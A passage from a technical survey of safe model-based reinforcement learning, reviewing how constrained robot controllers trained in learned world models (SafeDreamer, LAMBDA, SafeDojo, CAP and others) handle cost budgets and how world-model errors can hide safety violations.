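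Predicted cost is available at every training step, needs no new real data, and in principle lets the penalty weight rise before the robot has done any harm. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) used model-generated data to train simulated walking robots under constraints. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than model-free methods and met the constraints about as well. They also pointed out that enforcing a constraint requires accurate cost estimates, but the model's errors accumulate as a rollout gets longer.

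*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) instead adjusts the multiplier using the total cost of each real training episode, because its learned cost critic was too biased for the agent to learn safe policies. If the model predicts a third of the true cost everywhere, the multiplier can settle three times higher and cancel the error. But if the model predicts no cost for a particular hazard, no multiplier, however high, will penalise the policy for entering it. The system also receives the real cost only once per episode, after the harm has happened.

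### Constrained training with an ensemble and with a Bayesian model

*Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) introduced MBPPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO, a Lagrange multiplier and an ensemble of eight networks. The policy trains on imagined rollouts of 80 steps, and a randomly chosen network predicts each step. After each round of training, the algorithm checks whether the policy's reward has improved under more than 66% of the networks. If so, it continues with the same model. Otherwise, it collects new real data and retrains the model. This check ignores cost, so a policy that improves its reward by taking a shortcut the model wrongly predicts to be safe would pass it.

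Their real episodes last 750 steps, so an 80-step rollout misses most of the cost. They first scaled the budget of 18 per episode in proportion, to $18\times 80/750\approx 1.9$ per rollout, but the policy still violated the constraint, which they attribute to errors in the model. They therefore multiplied the budget by 0.02 instead, which leaves a limit of 0.36 per rollout, about a fifth of the proportional share. The starting point may also contribute, because rollouts begin where episodes begin, and if that area is usually clear of hazards, the first 80 steps will be safer than the rest. The factor of 0.02 works as a safety margin for model error. The multiplier removes the need to guess a penalty, but the designer still has to find this factor by trial, and too small a factor makes the policy earn little reward.

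On two navigation tasks with 15 hazards each, MBPPO-Lagrangian matched the reward of model-free PPO with a multiplier using a third to a quarter of the real steps, and committed about 60% fewer violations in total. These figures also show something less flattering. A method that needs a third to a quarter of the steps but commits 40% of the violations has more violations per step, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6. The robot did less harm because its training was shorter, and not because it was more careful during training. The method also struggled with the four-legged Doggo. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that a cautious robot explores less and so gives its model less varied data to learn from. (The multiplier update appears in their paper with a minus sign, which would make cost cheaper whenever the policy exceeded its budget. The standard form has a plus.)

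*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to camera images with an algorithm called LAMBDA. LAMBDA uses a recurrent latent world model, like SafeDreamer's, but treats the model's weights as uncertain. A technique called SWAG tracks the weights as they change during training and fits a normal distribution to them, and LAMBDA samples five models from that distribution. This takes less memory and computation than training five large world models separately.

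For each starting state, LAMBDA imagines what would follow in all five models, then takes the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates. It trains its policy with the augmented penalty $\Psi$ and adjusts the multiplier according to the imagined cost. Suppose the models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 20 and 40 against a budget of 25. The average, 21, would lower the multiplier, but LAMBDA uses 40, which raises it. Using the highest reward estimate encourages the robot to try things that might work well, while using the highest cost estimate discourages things that might be dangerous. A version that used the average of the five models was less safe and less successful.

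LAMBDA was the only method tested that ended within the budget of 25 on all six standard Safety Gym tasks. It trained for one or two million real steps, against 10 million for the model-free methods and 100 million when those methods controlled the Doggo robot. It failed to learn to push a box, which As and colleagues attribute to how little the camera shows in that task. For every real episode of 1,000 steps, the agent practised for about 12 million imagined steps.

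Over all of training, however, its cost per step was similar to that of the model-free methods. Its total cost was still much lower because it trained for a fifth to a fiftieth as long. As and colleagues acknowledge that their agent satisfies the constraint at the end of training but not throughout. They suggest that building in knowledge of which states are costly might one day let an agent learn without any real violations.

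### How SafeDreamer trains its policy

Huang and colleagues released SafeDreamer in 2023 and published it at a conference in 2024. Its background version trains a policy on the world model's predictions instead of planning each move. Each training step starts from a batch of recorded images, which the world model turns into latent states. From each state, the policy chooses actions and the model predicts 15 latent states with their rewards and costs. The robot holds each action for four simulator steps, so the 15 predictions cover about 60 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

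To estimate the cost that follows from a state, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the rollout:

$$C_t=c_t+\gamma\big[(1-\kappa)\,V_c(s_{t+1})+\kappa\,C_{t+1}\big],\qquad C_{15}=V_c(s_{15}).$$

Here $c_t$ is the predicted cost of the current step, $V_c$ is the cost critic, $\gamma$ is 0.997 and the blending weight $\kappa$ is 0.95. Suppose the current step is safe and the critic predicts a cost of 0.4 from the next state onward, but the rest of the imagined rollout runs into a hazard and gives $C_{t+1}=1.2$. The blended estimate is then about 1.16, much closer to the rollout's value than to the critic's.

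The critic matters much more at the end of the rollout. With $\gamma=0.997$, costs hundreds of steps away still count. If cost were spread evenly through an episode, the 15 imagined steps would contain only about 4% of the discounted total, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. The world model can predict an imminent collision, but whether the policy keeps to a long-term budget depends largely on the critic.

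The policy then learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{15}\big[R_t+\eta\,\mathcal{H}_t\big]+\Psi,\qquad \Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{15}C_t-b.$$

$R_t$ is the reward counterpart of $C_t$, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is a small bonus for keeping actions varied, and $\Psi$ is the augmented penalty with its excess $\Delta$ now calculated from imagined costs. The multiplier also follows imagined cost in this version. (When the online planner uses a multiplier, real episode cost drives it.)

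Huang and colleagues add up the estimates $C_1$ to $C_{15}$, which helps explain the low costs. They chose the sum because it brought the policy closer to zero cost. An average would be the more natural summary, since the estimates overlap, with each covering the whole future from its own step. With a budget of 2, summing means that the average estimate has to stay below about 0.13. The real limit is therefore far stricter than the stated one, much like the margin in MBPPO-Lagrangian.

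### What "nearly zero cost" covers

The main experiment used five navigation tasks with camera images, two million training steps and five runs of each task. SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. Huang and colleagues had reduced LAMBDA's budget from 25 to 2 to match their own, so a looser limit doesn't explain the gap. But SafeDreamer also builds on DreamerV3, a much stronger world model than the original Dreamer that LAMBDA uses, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from SafeDreamer's handling of cost.

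Comparing SafeDreamer with DreamerV3 itself better isolates the effect of the safety components. On the easier goal task and the box-pushing task, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward with almost no cost. In a car-racing game where skidding counts as unsafe, it cut cost from 580 to 0.04 per episode and lost less than 2% of the reward. On a Formula One track seen from the driver's position, cost fell from 56 to 0.4, but reward fell by about a fifth. Because the multiplier depended only on imagined costs, these results suggest that the world model predicted cost well in the situations the final policy reached.

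All these costs come from test episodes after training, so "nearly zero cost" describes the trained policy and not the training itself. Huang and colleagues show the cost rate during training only as curves, with no totals. They say their agents behaved safely from early on, but the first data come from a random policy, and on the Formula One track cost came close to zero only after 1.5 million steps. Even an agent that met a budget of 2 exactly in every episode from the first would go through 4,000 unsafe steps in two million. That is a modest number for a simulated robot rolling over painted circles, but it would be unacceptable for a machine working near people.

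A multiplier can only discourage harm that the latent state represents. This probably explains why, in Huang and colleagues' ablations, cost fell less with a smaller latent code and not at all without the image-reconstruction loss. If the code leaves out a small vase, the predicted cost of hitting it is too low, and raising the multiplier does little to correct that.

A smaller budget brought cost closer to zero but also tended to reduce reward. With a budget of zero, the policy could still learn some tasks, but it needed more data.

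### A robot arm that practises in generated video

SafeDreamer learns a separate world model from scratch for every task, whereas *SafeDojo* (2026) starts from large pretrained models. Its policy is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Its world model is Wan 2.2, a 14-billion-parameter video generator that the researchers adapted to predict what the camera will see after a given sequence of movements.

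The system learned about collisions from a simulator before policy training began. For each of four groups of tasks, the researchers collected 1,500 recorded attempts, half of which included a collision.

1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy imagines 16 attempts at the task. It proposes movements in chunks of eight steps, and the world model generates eight video frames for each chunk.
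2. A success classifier looks at each generated frame and estimates whether the robot has completed the task. The average over all frames is the attempt's reward $r_i$.
3. A separate safety network predicts the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. It uses the world model's latent state before the chunk begins, together with the proposed movements. The average of the 16 highest chances is the attempt's cost $c_i$.
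4. The algorithm compares the attempts with one another and makes the better ones more likely.

Averaging only the 16 highest predicted chances keeps a short collision from being diluted in a long attempt. If the arm hits a box for 16 steps out of 240, and the predicted chance is 0.9 at each of those steps and zero elsewhere, the average over all steps is only 0.06, while the average of the top 16 is 0.9.

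The comparison in the last step uses GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of its group and therefore needs no critic. SafeDojo computes this score separately for reward and cost, then combines them with a multiplier $\eta$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c},\qquad \eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\eta+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\big).$$

The bars are group averages, the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations within the group, and 0.2 is the budget. If the group's average cost is 0.4, $\eta$ rises by 0.01. The scores are relative to the group, so an attempt with a cost of 0.6 counts as safe if the others average 0.8. The budget affects training only through $\eta$.

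Training may end before the multiplier $\eta$ reaches a suitable value. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so a single update can lower $\eta$ by at most 0.01, and a training run has only 20 to 100 updates. Moving from 0.6 to 0.2 would take at least 40. The starting value therefore has a large effect. In a test on one task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 38% of attempts when $\eta$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. In a related test, fixing $\eta$ instead of adapting it lowered the rate only from 48% to 46%. With so few updates, SafeDojo works much like a method with a hand-tuned penalty, although it has the form of a constrained method.

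### Results in simulation and on a real arm

SafeLIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm must move household objects past obstacles. At Level I, the obstacles stand near the target object. A "safe success" is an attempt that completes the task without touching an obstacle. The table compares SafeDojo with four alternatives that start from the same trained policy. It also includes results from real Franka arms that had to work around a box in their path.

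| Method | Level I: task success (%) | Level I: safe success (%) | Level I: no collision (%) | Franka: safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 10 |
| AEGIS, filters actions at run time | 32.4 | 28.5 | 81.5 | 16 |
| SafeVLA, constrained but model-free | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 36 |
| WMPO, world model without a constraint | 60.6 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 18 |
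| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 70 |

At Level I, SafeDojo has the highest rate of safe success, 8.25 percentage points ahead of SafeVLA. It avoided collisions only slightly more often than SafeVLA (72.8% of attempts against 71.3%, averaging the per-task figures), so most of its lead comes from completing more tasks. Its advantage in collision avoidance is larger over WMPO, at about eight points. WMPO also trains in a world model but has no constraint. At Level II, where the obstacles stand further along the path and no method had any extra training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA are nearly equal on safe success (49.6% and 49.5%), and SafeVLA collided less often.

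The results on real arms favour SafeDojo much more strongly. Over five tasks with ten attempts each, it completed 38 of 50 attempts and touched the box in 3 of those. WMPO completed 26 and touched the box in 17. This is good evidence that a separate safety signal changes what a policy learns inside a world model, though ten attempts per task is a small sample and the only obstacle was a box.

SafeDojo also needed fewer unsafe examples than SafeVLA. It used 750 simulated attempts with collisions for each group of tasks, and training the policy in imagination added none. Training SafeVLA on one of those groups produced 4,282 unsafe attempts. For the real arms, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and collected no unsafe examples. Training in imagination avoided almost all real violations in this case, but only because a simulator had supplied the collisions beforehand.

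### Whether realistic video predicts real contact

A video generator learns to produce plausible images, but these can still be wrong about contact. If a frame 256 pixels wide shows a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4 millimetres, so an arm that clears a glass may look almost the same as one that knocks it over until the glass moves. A generator could show the glass staying upright in both cases.

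The measurements in *SafeDojo* suggest that overall video realism is a poor guide. The table shows two measures of video quality for each group of tasks. Fréchet video distance compares the general statistics of generated and real video (lower is better), and PSNR measures how closely each generated frame matches the real one (higher is better). The last column is the chance that the safety network scores a random step with contact higher than a random step without contact.

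| Task group | Fréchet video distance | PSNR | Contact ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.9 | 24.6 | 97.0 |
| Goal | 137.8 | 22.1 | 94.6 |
| Object | 147.9 | 23.5 | 92.7 |
| Long | 97.7 | 21.9 | 91.3 |

The Long tasks, which require two placements in a row, have nearly the best video distance and the worst contact prediction. Their video looks natural but matches the real frames least closely. Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a world model with convincing video can still be the weakest at predicting contact.

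The choice of inputs for the safety network supports the same conclusion. By default, the network uses the current latent state and the proposed movements, but not the frames the model is about to generate. On the one task tested, a version that used only the predicted future had a safe success rate of 36%, compared with 48% for the default. Adding the predictions to the default inputs raised safe success to 50% but lowered task success from 60% to 58%, perhaps because prediction errors made the signals noisier.

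Ranking contacts correctly is also not enough to enforce a budget. If the network halved every predicted chance of contact, the ranking would stay the same, but an attempt with a true cost of 0.3 would appear to be within the limit of 0.2. The final policy in the test above had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but the researchers note that this does not show that the real constraint holds. The labels record only whether the arm touched an obstacle, so a light brush counts the same as a blow that breaks something.

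The contact scores also come from recorded attempts, but policy training favours movements that the network rates as safe, including any it wrongly rates as safe.

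## Correcting for model errors that hide violations

Training in imagination favours the plans that the model scores highest, and some of those scores are high only because the model is wrong. Most model errors are harmless, but the dangerous ones make an unsafe plan look safe. They are one form of what Wang and colleagues call decision-critical errors, which change a decision relevant to safety. A predicted position can be wrong by half a metre on open floor without changing any such decision, but beside a pillar an error of a centimetre may be enough to change one.

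### Three ways errors hide danger

Errors compound because the model predicts each imagined step from its own previous prediction. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) relates their growth to a number $L$, the largest factor by which the model can magnify a difference between two states in one step. If each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the error after $k$ steps is at most

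$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

With 1 cm of new error per step, a 15-step rollout can be off by 8 cm if $L=0.9$, by 15 cm if $L=1$ and by 72 cm if $L=1.2$. A predicted near miss could be a real collision. These are worst cases, and the actual error varies a lot between rollouts. When Remonda and colleagues measured prediction error on a simulated cart-pole, the average error rose sharply after about seven steps, yet some predictions 19 steps ahead were more accurate than the average prediction one step ahead.

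Model errors also grow with distance from the training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the error in a policy's predicted value by two terms, one for the model's error on its training data and one for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected those data. A model can therefore be accurate on its training data but inaccurate for the policy being trained with it. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) give a real example of acting on wrong dynamics, in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person.

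The third problem is that optimisation selects for model errors. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 candidate plans, 900 of which cut across a hazard and have higher reward than any of the 100 safe ones. The model recognises 98% of the unsafe plans, so the other 18 pass the safety check along with the 100 safe ones. The planner picks the plan with the highest reward, which must be one of those 18. The robot therefore acts unsafely every time, even though the model classifies 98.2% of the plans correctly.

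The next table shows how accurate the model would have to be, if it misses each unsafe plan independently.

| Unsafe plans the model misses | Average number that pass | Chance that the planner picks an unsafe plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.009 | 0.9% |

Even in the last row, a robot that faced a hundred such choices per episode would make at least one unsafe choice in 59% of episodes. Searching over more candidates makes this worse, because ten times as many unsafe plans would get through if there were ten times as many candidates.

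Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a reversal, where one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. The paper proves that if an agent can choose from all policies, some reversal exists unless the model ranks every pair correctly or rates all policies the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent reversals. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the reversal may be tiny.

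The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can look before large reversals become possible. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

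The horizon can be at most about 33 steps with $\delta=0.001$, and only 8 with $\delta=0.02$, if the model must never rank a policy above one that is better by more than one point of reward. The usual $\gamma=0.99$ gives a horizon of 100 steps. The same arithmetic applies to cost, so a model that misplaces 2% of the probability could rank a policy as safer than one that actually takes far fewer unsafe steps.

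### Measured cases of exploitation

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) had a planner use released world models that predict from camera images to search for actions that lead to a goal. They carried out the planner's best plan after every round of the search. In one task, where the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Throughout the search, the model predicted that the plans ended closer and closer to the goal.

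In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the search lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round. The other six lost at most 8%, so exploitation of model errors is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues also found that, in the two-room task, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidate plans was real at round 10, but only 44% at round 20, when the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

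They traced the errors in this task to faulty data. In the training images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record a move of only one. The model learned both rates and still scored normally on held-out data, and the planner found plans that relied on the contradiction. Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success to only 52%, and it lowered success in two other tasks.

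In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) reports a larger gap between imagined and real reward. DreamerV3, the world-model agent on which SafeDreamer builds, trained in a maze where reward was rare. After 500,000 steps, its average imagined reward was 1.50, against 0.03 in its real experience. The mismatch between the latent states it predicted and those it inferred from observations had been falling, which would normally indicate progress. When the maze gave frequent rewards, the reward gap nearly vanished. Violations are also rare, so a learned cost predictor may have the same problem, although the experiment did not include a cost. Khassanov proposes a remedy and forecasts, but has not measured, a 14-fold reduction in the reward gap.

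*Dream-MPC* (2026), however, finds only small differences between predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of a task in which a two-link arm swings upright. The paper attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. That explanation is plausible and agrees with the horizon formula above, but the comparison covers only one task.

These experiments all measured missed goals or overestimated reward, not violations. The mechanism should carry over, because a planner with a cost limit can exploit an underestimated cost just as much as an overestimated reward. A second plan raised success to 88% in the two-room task, but replanning is a weaker remedy for safety because it cannot undo a collision.

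### How far real cost can exceed predicted cost

An algorithm can allow for model error if it has a bound on how much the model could underestimate cost. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma, Shen and colleagues, derives such a bound, called the cost simulation lemma, and uses it to build a method called CAP.

Let $J_c$ be a policy's real expected total cost, $\hat J_c$ the total the model predicts, and $V_c(s)$ the real cost still to come from state $s$. Imagine a mixed run in which the model supplies the first $j$ steps and the real world supplies the rest, and call its expected cost $W_j$. Then $W_0=J_c$, and $W_j$ approaches $\hat J_c$ as $j$ grows, so the gap is a sum of small changes:

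$$J_c-\hat J_c=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\,(W_j-W_{j+1}).$$

The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ at only one point. Both use the model to reach state $s_j$, and both take action $a_j$. In the run for $W_j$ the next state comes from the real dynamics $T$, and in the run for $W_{j+1}$ it comes from the model $\hat T$. Both then continue in the real world, so

$$W_j-W_{j+1}=\gamma^{\,j+1}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V_c(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}V_c(s')\Big].$$

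Now let $d(s,a)$ be the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and suppose $V_c$ always lies between 0 and $\beta$. Moving a share $d$ of the probability can change the average of $V_c$ by at most $\beta d$. Adding up all the steps gives the lemma:

$$J_c\;\le\;\hat J_c+\gamma\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,d(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The average on the right is over states that the model's rollouts visit, so an algorithm can calculate it without acting in the real world if it has an upper bound on $d$.

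The bound grows quickly with model error. With costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible total cost is 100, so $\beta=100$. If the model misplaces 0.001 of the probability at every step, the discounted sum is 0.1 and the lemma adds $0.99\times100\times0.1=9.9$ to the predicted cost. If the model misplaces 0.02, the lemma adds 198. No policy's total cost can exceed 100, so that bound is uninformative even though the model places 98% of the probability correctly. The bound is this loose because the effective horizon of 100 steps enters twice, once through $\beta$ and once through the sum.

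Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where part of the excess comes from. The usual argument lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. Counting each share only once, they get a largest possible gap of

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

The bound is 9.0 for $d=0.001$ and 66.4 for $d=0.02$. It cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a case exists that reaches it. In terms of cost, the model in this case predicts that a robot will stay on clear floor forever, but the robot actually has a probability $d$ of getting stuck in a hazard at each step.

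Most errors do far less harm than getting stuck forever. If a wrong prediction could never lead to more than five extra unsafe steps, $\beta$ would be 5, and the lemma would add 0.5 instead of 9.9. An engineer who knows that mistakes are recoverable can therefore use a much smaller margin, though recoverability is hard to prove for a real robot.

### Charging for uncertainty

CAP adds the possible error to the cost of each step. If $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the model distance $d(s,a)$, the policy has to keep the inflated cost

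$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\beta\,u(s,a)$$

within the budget. By the lemma, a policy that does so in the model also keeps its real cost within the budget. With a budget of 25 and $u=0.001$ everywhere, the inflation uses up 9.9, and predicted cost may be at most 15.1. With $u=0.0026$ the inflation alone exceeds 25, and no policy qualifies.

In a world small enough to list every state, Ma and colleagues obtain $u$ by counting. If the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n(s,a)$ times, they set

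$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that satisfies the inflated constraint is then safe in the real world. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/K$ extends the guarantee to all the policies used in $K$ rounds of training, at little extra cost because $\delta$ is inside a logarithm. This is a stronger promise than a safe final policy, and unlike the Gaussian-process guarantees described earlier, it doesn't require a known bound on the dynamics.

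This correction requires an enormous amount of data. In an 8-by-8 grid with four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about $8.9/\sqrt n$, so the agent has to try every action in every state 80 times before $u$ drops below 1, the largest distance possible, and 79 million times before it reaches 0.001. Ma and colleagues accept that the penalty may be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint. In practice, they use $\kappa/\sqrt n$, with an adjustable weight $\kappa$.

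Larger problems have no counts to use, so $u$ is a heuristic and the guarantee no longer applies. For a simulated running robot, $u$ is the largest spread that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state. This spread is predicted noise rather than disagreement between the networks, so it can be small even where their predictions conflict. For camera images, $u$ is the disagreement between five one-step predictors.

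After each real episode, CAP adjusts the weight according to the observed cost $J_c$ and the budget $b$:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-b)\big).$$

The rule has the same form as a Lagrange multiplier update, but the weight applies to the model's uncertainty instead of the predicted cost. Unlike a multiplier, CAP can therefore penalise a hazard for which the model predicts no cost, if the model is uncertain there.

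A rule that adjusts $\kappa$ from observed cost raises it only after the agent has exceeded its budget, and lowers it again after every episode under budget. If a hazard appears in one episode out of fifty, the rule can shrink the margin over the 49 episodes before the agent meets the hazard. This is tolerable when a violation means going slightly too fast, but not when the first violation destroys the robot.

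### What CAP achieved

The first test used 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds in which each move had a one-in-five chance of slipping in a random direction. Each run produced 30 policies, one per round, and Ma and colleagues counted how many exceeded the cost limit.

| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | Policies over the limit, average per run | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by feedback | 0 | 0.494 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.454 |
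| Fixed at 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.468 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 6.0 | 0.468 |
| No penalty | 10.2 | 0.500 |

CAP had no violations in any of the 100 gridworlds and gave up only about 1% of the return. The paper presents this as confirmation of the theory, which seems too generous. A run collected 15,000 steps, or about 59 for each combination of state and action, and at that number the guaranteed penalty is still above 1 and would rule out practically everything. What the experiment supports is the adjustable weight. CAP also chose its starting weight sensibly, by beginning at a high value and halving it until some policy satisfied the constraint. (The appendix mentions that the first policy may break the limit, which is hard to square with a count of zero.)

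The larger tests used HalfCheetah, the running robot, with a speed limit, and Car-Racing, a top-down driving game in which any skid counts as a violation. A planner based on the constrained cross-entropy method chose CAP's actions. The table gives the number of training episodes with a violation. On HalfCheetah, the three versions of CAP trained for 100,000 steps and the model-free methods for a million. On Car-Racing, all of them trained for 200,000 steps.

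| Method | HalfCheetah: violating episodes | HalfCheetah: return | Car-Racing: violating episodes | Car-Racing: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 1.7 | 1,456 | 93.3 | 21.7 |
| CAP, $\kappa$ fixed at 1 | 0 | 1,093 | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| CAP, no penalty | 80 | 1,588 | 184 | 26.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 108 | 1,437 | 101.3 | −3.2 |
| FOCOPS | 202.8 | 1,591 | 172 | 16.2 |
| PPO, no constraint | 378 | 2,791 | 196 | 48.8 |

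CAP did well on HalfCheetah, earning about as much reward as the two constrained model-free methods with a tenth of the data. It broke the limit in only 1.7% of its episodes, against 11% to 38% for the model-free methods, so the safety benefit doesn't come only from a shorter training run. At 100,000 steps the model-free methods had no violations, but only because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. The penalty matters, since the same planner without it broke the limit in 80 of 100 episodes.

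The case for adjusting the penalty is weaker here. A fixed weight of 1 produced no violations, though it earned a quarter less reward, and the adjustable weight also started at 1. Starting it at 0.1 might have led to many more violations before the feedback raised it enough, because a fixed weight of 0.1 led to 70.

Car-Racing was much harder, and CAP skidded in almost half of its 200 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian did only slightly worse, skidding in 101.3 episodes, but it barely drove and ended up standing still. FOCOPS did drive, and it had nearly twice as many violating episodes as CAP. Because the cost limit is zero and observed cost can never be below zero, $\kappa$ can rise but never fall, so the rule can only make the agent more cautious.

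### Ending rollouts before they go wrong

Many algorithms limit compounding errors by fixing rollouts at 10 or 15 steps. The cart-pole measurements showed how much a model's reliability varies, and a fixed length ignores this variation. Newer methods set the length according to the model's uncertainty. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that ends a rollout when the predictions of any two ensemble members differ by more than a threshold. In a test on a simulated reaching arm, the method without this cut-off did worse than the policy it was meant to improve.

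The difficulty is choosing the threshold. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) records the typical uncertainty at a chosen step near the end of a warm-up period, and later stops any rollout that exceeds it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes the threshold from the range of uncertainty on the training data and drops the fixed limit on length, so rollouts can run for as long as the model stays reliable. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates how much model error has built up over the whole rollout, not just at the current step. It also points out that the common practice of sampling a different ensemble member at every step makes imagined outcomes more varied than real ones.

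Ending a rollout early can hide violations, just as a short planning horizon can, because a rollout that stops at step 8 misses a crash at step 12. Either a cost critic or a penalty for reaching states where the model is uncertain has to account for the missing steps. The safety filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses the penalty. That seems the better default for safety, because a cost critic is also learned from data and is least reliable in the same unfamiliar states.

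### When every member of an ensemble is wrong

A planner can instead reject any plan that at least one ensemble member predicts to be unsafe. This catches an unsafe plan only if at least one member is right about it. If five members each miss 2% of unsafe plans independently, they all miss the same plan about three times in a billion, and practically none of the 900 unsafe plans would pass. But if half of those misses are common to all five members, 1% of the unsafe plans still pass, which is nine plans, and the planner picks one of them every time. Taking the highest cost estimate, as LAMBDA does, or imposing the constraint on every sampled model, as Vignola and colleagues do, also fails when all the models miss the same violation.

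Ensemble members share errors partly because they share data. In the two-room task, every model trained on the faulty positions learns the same contradiction. Tian and colleagues trained four more predictors and penalised plans on which the five disagreed. This caught some of the bad plans and raised success from 39% to 61%, but correcting the positions raised it to 82%.

Latent world models add a second cause. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started rollouts from unfamiliar states. An ensemble that predicted physical states became unstable, but its members disagreed strongly, which can serve as a warning. In a recurrent latent model, the rollout instead drifted towards familiar states, as described earlier, and disagreement gave no such warning. The model also overestimated returns when the familiar states were rewarding. A well-trained agent's familiar states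 are mostly safe too, so the same drift could hide an accident by moving the rollout into safe states. Berger and colleagues present their pictures of the drift as observations, not definitive findings. *Nothing to Disagree About* did not reproduce the effect in a different kind of latent model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps.

*Nothing to Disagree About* found a third cause, which may be the most serious. It trained three predictors on images of a robot pushing a block, then made the floor slippery so that the block kept sliding after each push. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its normal level, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of runs on the slippery floor, compared with 5% on the normal floor, where every alarm was false. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics,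 raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

The explanation is that all three predictors had learned to ignore the block's existing motion, the only clue that could have revealed the change. On the training floor the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the current image and the action were enough to predict its next position. The predictors never had to learn how fast it was already moving. When the researchers removed all signs of motion from the earlier images, the prediction error changed by only a few per cent, even on the slippery floor. The researchers conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, which is a reasonable inference, but they did not test one.

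An agent can still put some trust in disagreement for short rollouts in familiar conditions, although that is where it least needs the warning. One step ahead on the normal floor, disagreement ranked predictions by their real error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but this fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth imagined step. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error in the predicted image features for behaviour like that in the training task, but no clear relationship for random behaviour (0.03).

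### Checking a prediction against something else

A trust test compares a prediction with a second source of information. One such test checks a plan before the agent acts on it. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the action that would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the predicted future doesn't follow from the plan, and the planner adds a penalty. Their world models predict one state for every five actions, and the network can infer only the sum of those actions from two states, so the check compares sums. In the two-room task, this check raised success from 39% to 76%, significantly better than the penalty on disagreement, and added at most about 3% to planning time.

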